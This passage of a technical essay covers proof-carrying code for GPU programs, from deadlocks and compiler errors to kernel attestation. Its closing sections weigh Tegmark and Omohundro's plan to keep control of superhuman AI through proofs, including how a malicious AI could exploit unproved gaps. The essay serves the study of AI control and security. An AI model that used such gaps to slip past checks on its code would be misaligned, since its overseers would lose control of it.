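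These deadlocks waste a lot of computing time because the GPUs keep running while they wait, so they can show 100% utilization while making no progress. Pan and colleagues simulated a job with 3,072 GPUs, each using one queue. With a one in 100 million probability of calls in the wrong order, 3.59% of the simulated rounds ended in deadlock. The researchers chose that probability, so the result shows how sensitive large jobs are to misordered calls but doesn't show how often real jobs hang.

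It isn't enough for every pair of GPUs to agree on the order of the collectives they share:

| GPU | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X, with GPU 1 | Z, with GPU 2 |
| 1 | Y, with GPU 2 | X, with GPU 0 |
| 2 | Z, with GPU 0 | Y, with GPU 1 |

Each pair of GPUs shares only one collective, so no two GPUs can run their shared collectives in conflicting orders. The three GPUs still deadlock because GPU 0 waits for GPU 1, which waits for GPU 2, which waits for GPU 0.

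A simple certificate could rule this out. The producer numbers every collective, and the proof checker confirms that the numbers increase along each GPU's list of calls and that every member of a group makes all the group's calls. The unfinished collective with the lowest number can then always run, because its members have finished all their earlier calls and it is next in each of their queues. The same argument applies to each collective after it, so they all finish. No such numbering exists for the three GPUs above, because X would have to come before Z, Z before Y, and Y before X.

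This argument requires a fixed list of calls for each GPU. Without one, a run-time tool can help. Pan and colleagues built a communication library that sets aside a stuck collective and lets another run, which removes the deadlock whatever order the host programs make their calls in. They report speeds comparable to those of NVIDIA's library. *dl²* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead finds deadlocks by recording what a job does and looking for a cycle of processes waiting for one another. It found every deadlock in its tests without false alarms, but it can only analyse runs that have happened.

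### Types for message passing

A type system can check the order of communication before the program runs. In systems based on multiparty session types, the programmer describes the whole exchange, for instance "GPUs 0 and 1 sum 1,000 floating-point numbers, then GPU 0 sends one integer to GPU 1." The type checker derives each participant's part of this protocol and checks that participant's program against it. A program that makes the two calls in the wrong order, leaves one out, or passes an array of the wrong type won't compile.

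Session types also restrict the decisions a GPU can make on its own. Suppose each GPU checks its own results for a NaN and skips the all-reduce if it finds one. If only GPU 1 finds a NaN, GPU 0 waits for it forever. A session type would reject this program because GPU 1 changes the protocol without sending its choice to GPU 0. The programmer could fix it by having the GPUs first combine a flag that records whether any of them found a NaN. They would then either all skip the update or all perform it.

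These type systems can rule out deadlocks in programs that follow one protocol. A program that follows several protocols at once needs a further check for cycles between them, such as the numbering above. The basic versions also assume that no participant crashes. The types don't guarantee that the numbers are right, since 3 and 11 have the same type. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) proposes design-time checks for a wider range of errors, including counting a worker's contribution twice and reusing memory too early.

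### The rest of the host program

A policy for the host program has to cover much more than communication. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that 45.1% of the bug symptoms it studied occur only in distributed frameworks. The most common were setup failures, memory problems and poor performance. Developers could resolve many of the cases by changing software versions or settings, which a proof about the program's code might not cover.

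Different parts of the job call for different tools:

| Part of the job | What a policy could require | Most realistic tool |
|---|---|---|
| dynamic Python | the program carries out the checked plan | restriction to a smaller language |
| data loading | each example goes to exactly one device per pass | proof for the index arithmetic, run-time checks for the files |
| checkpoints | all the saved pieces belong to the same step | run-time check |
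| restarts | training resumes with the right data | proof of a small recovery procedure, run-time check of the saved state |
| devices joining or leaving | all devices switch to a new checked plan together | proof of each plan, run-time check of the switch |

Python is hard to verify because a program can replace its own functions while it runs. As with computation graphs, the consumer can run the checked plan instead of the Python code that produced it. The program that carries out the plan can then be small and fixed, and do little more than launch GPU kernels, call collectives and save data.

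Writing that program in a language designed for verification is possible but laborious. *Vosti* (2026) describes an engine for running language models, written in Verus, a verification system for Rust. The engine has 14,043 lines of code and 64,952 lines of proof, which take 53 seconds to check. Another 708 lines are assumptions about external operations, including certain CUDA calls. A training program would also have to handle the other items in the table.

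Data loading is better suited to proof. If four devices take turns, device d gets examples d, d + 4, d + 8 and so on. The argument that no two threads write the same vector element also shows that no two devices get the same example. The policy must also cover the case where the examples don't divide evenly. With ten examples, devices 0 and 1 get three each, and devices 2 and 3 get two each. If every device calls an all-reduce after each example, devices 0 and 1 will wait forever in their third call. The loader could drop the last two examples, or devices 2 and 3 could contribute zero to the third all-reduce. A proof about the loader can't show that the files contain the right data, but comparing their checksums with a trusted list would detect any change.

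A checkpoint is a saved copy of the job's state. If device 0 saves its part of the model after step 1,000 but device 1 saves its part after step 999, loading them together gives a model that training never produced. A proof could show that the saving code is correct as long as the disk works, but disks fail and files go missing. Before training resumes, a run-time check should therefore confirm that every piece is present, undamaged and from the same step.

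Restarts have a similar problem with data. Suppose a job crashes at step 1,050 and goes back to the checkpoint from step 1,000. If the data loader continues from step 1,050, the model loses the updates from the 50 batches in between, because the crash erased them. A recovery procedure small enough to verify could restore the weights, the position in the data and the random-number generator's state together.

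A change in the number of devices invalidates more of the proof. Suppose one of eight devices fails and the others continue, but the host program still divides the summed weight changes by eight. Every update is then an eighth too small. The producer could supply checked plans for several device counts in advance, and the host program could switch between them only at the end of a step.

No proof can prevent a device from failing, and detecting a failure takes judgement because a device that doesn't respond may be broken or slow. *Mycroft* (2025) describes silent timeouts and gradual slowdowns as continuing problems in training language models. The host program has to set a time limit, which will sometimes exclude a device that would have recovered.

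### FABRIC_EXT checks several devices together

A switch between plans is safe only if all the devices make it together. *The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (Yang and Quinn, 2026) presents FABRIC_EXT, which extends the eBPF approach to policies for moving data between GPUs, network hardware and shared memory. It has a mechanism for making coordinated changes across devices and a verifier that covers several devices at once. An administrator could use it, for example, to give urgent transfers priority over checkpoints.

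FABRIC_EXT compiles one policy into a separate small program for each device. Checking these programs one at a time could miss a cycle like this:

```
the GPU waits for the network card to report that a transfer is complete
the network card waits for the GPU to set its "ready" flag
the GPU sets the flag only after the transfer is complete
```

Programs that wait on each other in a cycle block forever, even if each wait looks reasonable on its own. The design requires the verifier to examine all the programs together and reject such cycles. It also limits how many operations one event can trigger, requires every retry to expire, and restricts each program to the memory and connections it is permitted to use.

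In a policy update, each device first loads its new program without activating it. Once all devices have accepted their programs, the host announces a new version number, and each event carries that number so the devices apply the same version. If any device can't load its program, all devices keep the old policy. A training job could use the same method to switch plans when devices join or leave.

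FABRIC_EXT is an early prototype. Its verifier accepted all 1,000 generated test cases and all 86 data movements from language-model workloads. But the three tests aimed at specific violations cover only excessive data transformations, excessive operations and retries that never expire. Yang and Quinn report no targeted test of the most interesting part of the design, the rule against waiting cycles. They modelled the shared-memory hardware instead of running policies on it, and their reported speedups also come from a model.

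Like gpu_ext, FABRIC_EXT analyses programs when they are loaded and accepts no proof from the producer. It checks policies for moving a training program's data, but not the program itself. Yang and Quinn note that a policy can pass every check and still set poor priorities. A version for training would need the ordered list of collectives each device will call, which a checked parallel plan could supply.

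## From the checked program to the instructions that run

In Necula and Lee's system, the consumer checked the exact machine code that the Alpha processor ran, so no compiler error could make a checked program unsafe. Proofs about GPU programs usually cover PTX or an earlier representation, and PTX goes through several more steps before the hardware runs it.

| Step | What could make a proof about PTX irrelevant | Whom the consumer has to trust |
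|---|---|---|
| ptxas or the driver translates the PTX | the machine code does something different | the compiler's developers |
| the driver loads the code and submits the launch | the GPU gets the wrong code, arguments or page tables | the developers of the driver and operating system |
| firmware on the GPU manages the work | the launch starts in the wrong state | the GPU's maker |
| the scheduler assigns thread blocks and warps | a thread gets past a barrier too early | the GPU's designers |
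| the processors and memory do the work | an instruction doesn't match its description, or a bit flips | the GPU's designers and whoever has physical access |

A proof that covers every schedule still holds if the scheduler changes the order in which thread blocks run. Hardware faults are harder to account for. In a row hammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and the safety policy may permit all of those accesses.

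### Errors in the last translation

NVIDIA's machine code is called SASS. *CuAsmRL* (2025) points out that ptxas is proprietary and that NVIDIA documents SASS only vaguely. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that the driver compiles the PTX again at run time if the program file has no SASS for the machine's GPU. A consumer may therefore not know in advance which instructions will run.

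Translating PTX to SASS changes the program a lot. PTX has typed variables, but SASS keeps values of every type in the same registers, as *CuLifter* (2026) describes. SASS also often attaches a condition to an instruction instead of jumping over it. According to *SFU-Sim* (2026), a PTX instruction for a special function, such as a reciprocal, can become one SASS instruction or a sequence that also scales the input and corrects the result.

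An NVIDIA compiler bug could let an optimization move memory accesses across memory barriers, according to a release note quoted in the forum post *About the memory access bug fixed in 'CUDA Ver11.5 Update1'*. That could bring back the race in the matrix multiplication even though the PTX has the barrier in the right place. The note doesn't identify which stage of the compiler was at fault.

Users have reported other errors. In *Miscompilation of indirect call with an explicitly specified list of call targets*, the user supplies PTX and the resulting SASS, in which called functions overwrite registers that their caller still needs. If such a register held the address of an output vector, the next store could write to almost any address. *PTX miscompiled to SASS in a specific case (shared memory buffer index)?* concerns a wrong index into shared memory. In *Kernel returns incorrect result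 with CUDA 12.6+*, the wrong answers disappear when the user turns off optimization in ptxas. This is weaker evidence of a compiler error, because optimization can also expose a mistake in the program itself.

The driver's compiler can change without any change to the program. In December 2025 a user reported in *Driver 591.44* that some programs ran incorrectly under that version.

None of this shows how common such errors are. Donaldson recalls that people who heard about GPUVerify often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. A student in his group then built CLsmith, which generates random programs in OpenCL, another GPU language, and compares the results from different compilers. It found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products. Those compilers start from OpenCL rather than PTX, so we can infer little about ptxas in particular from that number.

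#### When the compiler is correct

A correct compiler can also cause trouble if the program might do something that PTX leaves undefined. Koska and colleagues give an example with two threads and two locations, x and y, that both start at 0:

| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| read x | read y |
| if x was 1, make a misaligned access | write that value to x |
| write 1 to y | |

The misaligned access looks impossible in this order. Thread 0 would have to read 1 from x, which requires thread 1 to have read 1 from y, but thread 0 writes that 1 only after reading x. However, the compiler may move thread 0's write to the top, because the write always stores the same number. Thread 1 can then read 1 from y and copy it to x, and thread 0 can read it from x and make the misaligned access.

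A proof that follows the PTX instructions in order would miss this. The compiler has already reordered the instructions in SASS, so a proof at that level only has to show that no execution reaches a first undefined step. The GPU issues SASS instructions in order and doesn't run them speculatively, although memory accesses can still take effect out of order. Koska and colleagues therefore suggest modelling SASS as future work.

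### Formal models of GPU instructions

In 2019, *CUDA au Coq* (Ferrell, Duan and Hamlen) defined the meaning of PTX programs in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Programmers could prove facts about compiled PTX without trusting the compiler that produced it from CUDA. They still had to trust ptxas, which translates PTX into machine code, because the definitions don't cover that code.

The later models in Lean, including LARK's, stop there too. Koska and colleagues' model has 2,629 lines of definitions and covers 81 forms of PTX instructions, mostly the ones needed for their own examples.

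Work on SASS itself has mostly been reverse engineering. *Decoding CUDA Binary* (Hayes, Hua and colleagues) worked out the instruction encodings of several GPU generations and generated assemblers for them. *EoSS* (Avalos and Rogers) extracts instruction descriptions from data inside NVIDIA's tools and runs the instructions on real GPUs. Across seven architectures, from Volta to Blackwell, it found between 443 and 1,239 classes of executable instructions per architecture. Knowing which bits mean "add" falls far short of a formal account of what every instruction does to registers and memory.

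Researchers have built parts of such an account. *SFU-Sim* reproduces NVIDIA's special-function instruction bit for bit, and *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* covers the arithmetic of three generations of tensor cores. *CuLifter* and *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) translate SASS into forms that existing analysis tools can read. A formal semantics of the whole SASS instruction set does not appear to exist.

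### Closing the gap

NVIDIA could publish the instruction set. This would require the least work from outsiders, but NVIDIA would have to document a design that it now changes freely between generations. A manual would still leave some behavior unclear. PTX has a long public manual, but Koska and colleagues found ambiguous passages in it. They chose the reading that allows more outcomes, so a wrong choice would block a valid proof instead of permitting a false one.

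Someone could also write a verified assembler, with one proof that it translates every PTX program correctly. The proof would need a formal meaning for every SASS instruction the assembler can produce, and a new GPU generation would require more work. Encoding the instructions as bits is also harder because NVIDIA offers no public SASS assembler for its recent data-centre GPUs, though *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (2026) presents a tool that learns the encodings. The assembler would also have to choose registers and order instructions well to produce fast code.

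Translation validation leaves ptxas untrusted and checks its output after each compilation. For the vector addition, a validator would match the PTX variable index with the SASS register that holds it. It would then prove that:

- both programs compare this value with n
- a thread that fails the comparison stores nothing in either program
- every other thread loads from the same addresses and stores the same sum at the same place

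The PTX jumps over the store, while the SASS may make the store instruction conditional, but both produce the same formula. The validator would also have to check that no memory access had moved across a barrier. This check would catch errors like the one in CUDA 11.5.

This method needs definitions only for the instructions in the program being checked, so an early validator could support just a few instructions. However, a validator may fail to match a correct but heavily optimized program, and the consumer would then have to reject the program or recompile it with fewer optimizations. The comparison would also be valid only for programs with no undefined behavior, which the producer would have to prove separately. No validator for the translation from PTX to SASS appears to exist yet.

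### Checking AMD machine code

AMD publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets, so a consumer can check the machine code directly, as Necula and Lee did on the Alpha. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a validator that reads the machine code for an AMD RX 6900 XT when an application loads it. The validator checks that the code never uses an uninitialized register, that every memory access stays in a permitted region, and that every branch goes to a valid instruction. The consumer therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler. Like the Linux verifier, the validator does all the analysis itself, without a proof from the producer.

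One of their examples fills an array with a number, using up to 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes four bytes, so together they can write at most

```
128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes
```

The precondition requires the array to start more than that far below the end of the application's private memory. The validator assumes this when it proves the code safe, and Honeycomb checks the actual address against it at every launch.

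The machine code reads the block size, 256, from memory. If a GPU kernel could overwrite that number while running, the calculation above would no longer hold. Honeycomb therefore keeps the launch settings, arguments and code in memory that no application's GPU kernel may write to.

Mai and colleagues checked 149 GPU kernels. The slowest check took about 30 milliseconds, and the longest kernel had 11,297 instructions. The image classifier ResNet18 and the language model BERT needed no run-time checks. NanoGPT, a program for training language models, needed 44. These were in sorting code that uses one array's contents as positions in another.

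Honeycomb's validator can't follow some compiler optimizations. In one program, the compiler turned −1 − b into a single instruction that flips every bit of b. The two are equal in machine arithmetic, but the validator had no rule for this, so the researchers rewrote the source code. With PCC, the producer could have supplied a short proof that the two are equal. Honeycomb's policy also doesn't cover races or termination, so a consumer who wanted the full policy for vector addition would need a more powerful checker and probably certificates.

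### A proof for 1,024 elements, reused for 1,000

Suppose a producer writes a vector addition for exactly 1,024 elements. With 4 blocks of 256 threads, each thread handles one element, so the code needs no guard. The proof is valid because the index i is at most 1,023 and the precondition permits access to elements 0 to 1,023.

The consumer then runs the same code, with the same launch dimensions, on vectors of 1,000 elements. The host program no longer meets the condition the proof relies on, so the proof doesn't apply, and the last 24 threads write past the end of C. If A comes directly after C in memory, thread 1,000 may overwrite A[0] before thread 0 reads it, which would make C[0] wrong even though it is inside the vector.

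A certificate therefore has to specify more than the code:

| What the proof relies on | What to check at launch |
|---|---|
| the exact machine code | its cryptographic hash |
| the launch dimensions | the numbers of blocks and threads |
| the tensor shapes | the shapes in the host program's request |
| the buffers' addresses and sizes | the record of GPU memory allocations |
| an output that overlaps no input | the start and end of each buffer |
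| no other writes during the launch | the order of other launches and copies |

The fourth check catches the mistake here, because C has 4,000 bytes and the certificate requires 4,096. If the proof is about PTX, the certificate also has to record which machine code came from that PTX and which compiler version produced it. The consumer can leave the PTX out of the program file so that the driver can't recompile it.

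The producer can make the certificate less restrictive by adding a guard and proving the code safe for every n up to 1,024. The certificate then covers 1,000 elements, provided the launch passes n = 1000 and the vectors have that length.

For a matrix multiplication, Honeycomb makes 41 of these comparisons in about 0.04 microseconds. But launching an empty GPU kernel takes 25 microseconds instead of 13, because protected software on the CPU has to handle each request.

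### What WarpGuard measures

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) is designed for machines such as robots, where an attacker might exploit a bug in the application to start the wrong GPU kernel. At each launch, it records a hash of the kernel, the numbers of blocks and threads, and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch. It also traces which parts of the kernel run, and a separate verifier compares the trace with the paths the code allows.

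If the operating system, driver and CUDA software can be trusted, the record can show that a launch used an approved GPU kernel with approved dimensions. WarpGuard doesn't record arguments, tensor shapes or buffer sizes. The launches for 1,024 and 1,000 elements use the same code and dimensions, so their records look the same. Their traces also match, because every thread takes the same path through the code.

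The hash is also weaker than PCC would need. The design computes it from each instruction's position and opcode, and an opcode normally excludes registers and constants. If so, an attacker could change a guard from i < 1000 to i < 1024 without changing the hash. Lindenmeier and colleagues also write that the hash covers all the instruction bytes, which would catch this change, so the two descriptions conflict. Either way, the prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to withstand deliberate collisions. A cryptographic hash of the complete binary would fix both problems.

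The code could also change after the measurement. On NVIDIA GPUs, a program can execute code from writable memory, so an unproved GPU kernel might overwrite a proved one in the same context. WarpGuard isn't designed to stop this kind of attack, and it reuses each hash after the first launch.

WarpGuard detected a real attack in which a buffer overflow on the GPU overwrote a return address and sent the program into a function it should never have called. A memory-safety proof that covered the stack would rule out that overflow, so proved code wouldn't need WarpGuard's tracing. On eight image-processing models, tracing each function made the programs 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and tracing each small block of instructions made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the slowdown came from the general tools that insert the tracing code.

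The prototype reports violations instead of preventing them, and a person has to compare the launch records with the policy. A PCC system would have to make that comparison automatically, before the GPU kernel starts.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) addresses only the binary. According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, it uses a protected area of the CPU to confirm, through a checksum, that a GPU kernel is unmodified before it runs. This check doesn't bind the launch to particular dimensions or buffers.

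### Where to put the checker

The simplest place for a proof checker is the host's driver. Zheng and colleagues put gpu_ext's verifier on the host, where memory is plentiful and the allocation records are easy to access. But whoever controls the operating system can skip the check, so a cloud customer who doesn't trust the provider's machine needs a different arrangement.

Honeycomb assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, the driver and the compiler. It runs the application in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The validator runs in a more privileged layer below the application's operating system. A second monitor sits between the GPU driver and the GPU, and stops the driver from, for example, mapping one application's private memory into another. While building this monitor, Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which the driver's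 developers have fixed.

| Place | Code to trust | Memory for checking | Exposure to a hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| host driver | about 1.5 million lines for Linux with an AMD GPU, plus AMD's libraries | plentiful | the host can skip the check |
| protected virtual machine and monitor | just over 82,000 lines in Honeycomb | plentiful | the host can refuse to run the code but shouldn't be able to bypass the check |
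| GPU firmware | the maker's firmware and the checker | probably scarce | low, if every launch goes through the firmware |
| separate processor | its own software and its connection to the GPU | up to the designer | low, if no command can go around it |

More than half of Honeycomb's trusted code is Rust's run-time library, and the validator has 12,299 lines. Honeycomb encrypts copies between the CPU and GPU, which lowers their peak speed from 10.6 to 2.2 GB per second. In the prototype, Mai and colleagues had not yet turned on the CPU's memory protection for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver, because of problems connecting the GPU to that machine.

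GPU firmware would be a good place for a proof checker, because it has access to the final machine code and the actual launch command. But the GPU accepts only firmware with a valid signature, so in practice the GPU's maker would have to add the checker. A small checker like Keel, whose C code comes with a proof, might fit, but Lean and its library of mathematics, which LARK's proofs require, probably wouldn't. Nobody appears to have built a proof checker into GPU firmware.

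A separate processor could have more memory and much less software than the host. Mai and colleagues describe an earlier system, HETEE, that reaches its GPUs through a dedicated controller, but the controller isolates the GPUs and does not check proofs. A separate processor would add hardware to every machine and would have to monitor every launch and every change to the GPU's page tables.

A consumer could check the long proof once, on a computer it trusts, and sign a short record containing the binary's hash and the launch conditions. The software next to the GPU would then only verify the signature, compare hashes and make a few dozen comparisons, which could fit in firmware.

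That software would still need correct information about memory. If a hostile driver reports that a 4,000-byte vector has 4,096 bytes, the comparison succeeds and the last 24 threads write to the 96 bytes past the end. Honeycomb's monitor keeps its own record of which application owns each page of GPU memory, so it doesn't rely on the driver for that. But a page is much larger than 96 bytes, so the record can't show where one vector ends and the next begins. To track those boundaries, the trusted software would have to allocate the vectors itself or keep its own list of them.

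## What a proof about the code says about the AI system

Necula and Lee wanted to protect an operating-system kernel from faulty packet filters. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro want to use PCC to keep control of AI systems more intelligent than people.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can prove a false theorem, however intelligent they are. An AI system could write code along with a proof that the code meets a safety specification, and people wouldn't have to trust the system or understand the proof. They would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be tiny. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. If every powerful GPU could run only code that came with such a proof, the specification would constrain even an AI system cleverer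 than its makers, as well as anyone who wanted to misuse one.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

In 2023, machine learning was already better than people at the first step for many tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to stay in charge of the second step, with help from AI, and considered the third and fourth steps the hard ones.

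### Cheap checking and long proofs

The third and fourth steps have become much easier since then. AI agents have proved GPU kernels correct, and AI tools helped write the roughly 85,000 lines of Lean behind Keel, the verified checker for Linux.

Checking a proof is fast only if the proof is short, though, and some true statements may have no short proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a malicious AI system might find. This is right in principle, because a computer has a finite number of states, and a list of every state it can reach, with a check that each is safe, would be a proof. But a program with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a true property of such a program has no shorter proof, nobody will ever prove it. The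 consumer would have to reject a safe program, and the producer would have to redesign it to make a short proof possible.

The argument also requires a GPU on which nobody can run unproved code. No such GPU appears to exist, and even if one did, its owner would have to trust everything between the checked program and the instructions the GPU runs.

### One GPU kernel, two models

Suppose such a GPU runs matrix multiplication code with a proof that the code computes XW for any matrices X and W of the right shapes. X is the input, and W contains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

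A toy model receives two numbers about each request. The first is 1 if the request is about chemistry, and the second is 1 if it is for a weapon. The model computes one score for answering and one for refusing, and does whichever has the higher score. A request for a chemical weapon is the row [1 1], and two sets of weights treat it differently:

| Model | First row of W | Second row of W | Score for answering | Score for refusing |
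|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| dangerous | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 4 | 0 |

The GPU kernel multiplies correctly for both models, and the same certificate is valid for both. The weights W are data to this code, just as packets are data to a packet filter. The theorem holds for every W, so a better proof of it wouldn't help distinguish one W from another.

The consumer could add a hash of the approved weights to the launch conditions. This would block other models, but like a signature, it would identify the model without providing evidence about its behavior.

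Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this problem and expect that powerful deployed PCC will "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They think neural networks are special because they learn so well, and that ordinary code could run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. An AI system might write out what it has learned as a program. Otherwise, another AI system could extract the algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

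Nobody appears to have converted a capable language model into code this way. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system may be unable to turn its own knowledge into code until it reaches human-level intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. Even if the toy model became three readable lines of code, the second step would remain unfinished, because someone would still have to define which requests are for a weapon.

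### Requirements about code and about the world

A proof that holds for any weights can guarantee limits on what a model is able to do, even though it can't be used to predict what the model will do within them. Suppose a language model controls a laboratory pump through a small program that reduces any requested flow above 10 millilitres a minute to 10. A proof that the program enforces this limit assumes nothing about the request, so it covers every model, including a dangerous one. The program protects the pump as long as the model has no other way to control it.

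Whether 10 millilitres a minute is safe depends on what is in the tank and where it flows, and the program contains neither fact. Other requirements differ in the same way:

| Requirement | What its definition needs besides a model of the computer |
|---|---|
| the program writes only to its own memory | nothing |
| it stops within a billion instructions | nothing |
| it sends only commands from a fixed list | nothing |
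| it stops working after a certain date | a clock that nobody can set back |
| it runs in only one country | a location signal that nobody can fake |
| it never gives useful advice on making a weapon | what readers already know and could do with the advice |
| it never designs DNA that harms people | a model of human biology |

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest expiry dates and location limits as applications of their method and list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

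### Certificates for trained networks

A proof can also be about a particular set of weights. A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that none of those inputs produces an unsafe output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so most verifiers for large networks will sometimes fail to prove a true claim.

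Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, that computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x). This is the absolute value of x, so y should never exceed 1. Each of the two terms is at most 1, but that shows only that y is at most 2. A verifier can do better by considering two cases:

| Case | The two terms | What follows | Why y can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x and 0 | y − x = 0 | x is at most 1, so y − x would be positive |
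| x ≤ 0 | 0 and −x | y + x = 0 | x is at least −1, so y + x would be positive |

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) works with certificates of this kind, which contain the tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers. The proof checker multiplies the network's equations by these numbers, adds the resulting equations, and confirms that the sum contradicts the known bounds. In the first case above, the equations are y − relu(x) − relu(−x) = 0, relu(x) − x = 0 and relu(−x) = 0. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives y − x = 0. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possible input.

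Each further relu can double the number of cases. Verifiers avoid most of the splits by computing tighter bounds, but this may not be enough. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method that gave every true claim a reasonably short certificate might be impossible, since it would resolve a major open problem in complexity theory by proving NP = coNP. A false claim is easier to settle because a single bad input refutes it.

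Certificates tend to be extremely large. Isac and colleagues reduced the average certificate size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, by removing facts that the verifier had derived but the proof didn't need. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the claim for a smaller network and then proving that the result carries over to the original.

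The checkers can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the checker in Marabou, a well-known verifier, is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect its result. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids rounding by using exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for network certificates that has itself been proved correct.

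### How large the verified networks are

With most verifiers, users still have to take the results on trust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each tool had up to 3,373 problems to solve in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 problems solved. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code.

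NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. Certificates would let users catch false claims of safety, whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier. The organizers describe requiring certificates as "a longer term goal".

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the claims about it concerned only whether an image keeps its label after small changes to some or all of its pixels. Two image classifiers built as transformers, the design that language models use, had no more than 76,000 parameters each. For these, the verifiers had to show that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

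Some claims are closer to what people mean by safety. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers about the positions and movements of aircraft, and recommends turns to avoid a collision. A requirement can therefore refer to the aircraft directly, but whether the recommended turn prevents a collision also depends on how the aircraft fly.

Another set of problems concerns filters for chatbots. One network recognizes medical queries, and another recognizes users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers took a sentence, generated many variations with the same meaning, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the filter recognizes every point in the box. A new paraphrase could still fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't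 cover the language model that produces the numbers.

*TorchLean* shows how much harder it can be to get a fully checked result. On 30 problems about recognizing handwritten digits, the methods checked in Lean proved 6 claims, while an outside solver reported 13. TorchLean accepts an outside solver's result only if Lean can replay its certificate.

TorchLean proves theorems about a computation graph and assumes that the GPU kernels compute what the graph specifies. A proof about each kernel, such as one from LARK, could replace that assumption if both proofs treated rounding compatibly. Proofs about code can therefore support a proof about a network's behavior, but someone must still prove the claim about the weights.

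### Why language models are harder

A language model has too many possible inputs to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every sequence. Practical verification needs a set of inputs with enough structure for a tool to reason about all of them together.

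*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves facts about parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It certifies properties of the attention step in each of the first two of the model's 12 layers, for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. Proving a claim about the text the model writes would take much more than a proof about attention in one layer.

### Who defines harm?

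Larger proofs about networks would still need a definition of an unsafe output. For example, the Center for AI Safety describes a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. In response, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. That proof would require a definition of a harmful sequence and a model of what each sequence does in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

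A simplified model of the body would make proofs easier, but the proofs would rule out only the harms that the model includes. Necula and Lee accepted a similar limit when they left timing and interrupts out of their abstract machine. Omissions are more serious in a model of the body, because an attacker could look for a virus that works in a way the model leaves out.

The proof would also need facts about the people it is supposed to protect. A protein that is harmless to most people may kill someone with an allergy, and nobody can measure everyone's body in advance. Someone would also have to confirm that the real synthesis machine matches the one in the proof, down to its valves and wiring.

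Tegmark and Omohundro reply that provable safety can achieve a lot before anyone knows how to define harm to humans. They would start with requirements that are easier to state, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from getting into a computer. They also want to verify cryptographic protocols and the software that controls critical infrastructure.

This is a good reason to build such systems, even if the larger plan fails. If a proof rules out every software bug that would let an outsider copy a model's weights, a thief has to steal a password or bribe an employee instead. The proof can't prevent that, because a stolen password is still a valid credential, but the thief has fewer ways to get the weights. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to develop verified software, but argues that this is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety" and that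 developing only verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

AI-written proofs strengthen the case for this more modest plan. Verified software has been rare partly because it took so much skilled labour, and AI agents can now do much of that work. The agents could also draft specifications, but a proof checker can't establish whether a specification captures what people care about.

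LARK avoids a small version of this problem by using fixed code, not an agent, to generate the statement of each theorem. This works for matrix multiplication because everyone agrees on what the product of two matrices is, but there is no comparable definition of harm.
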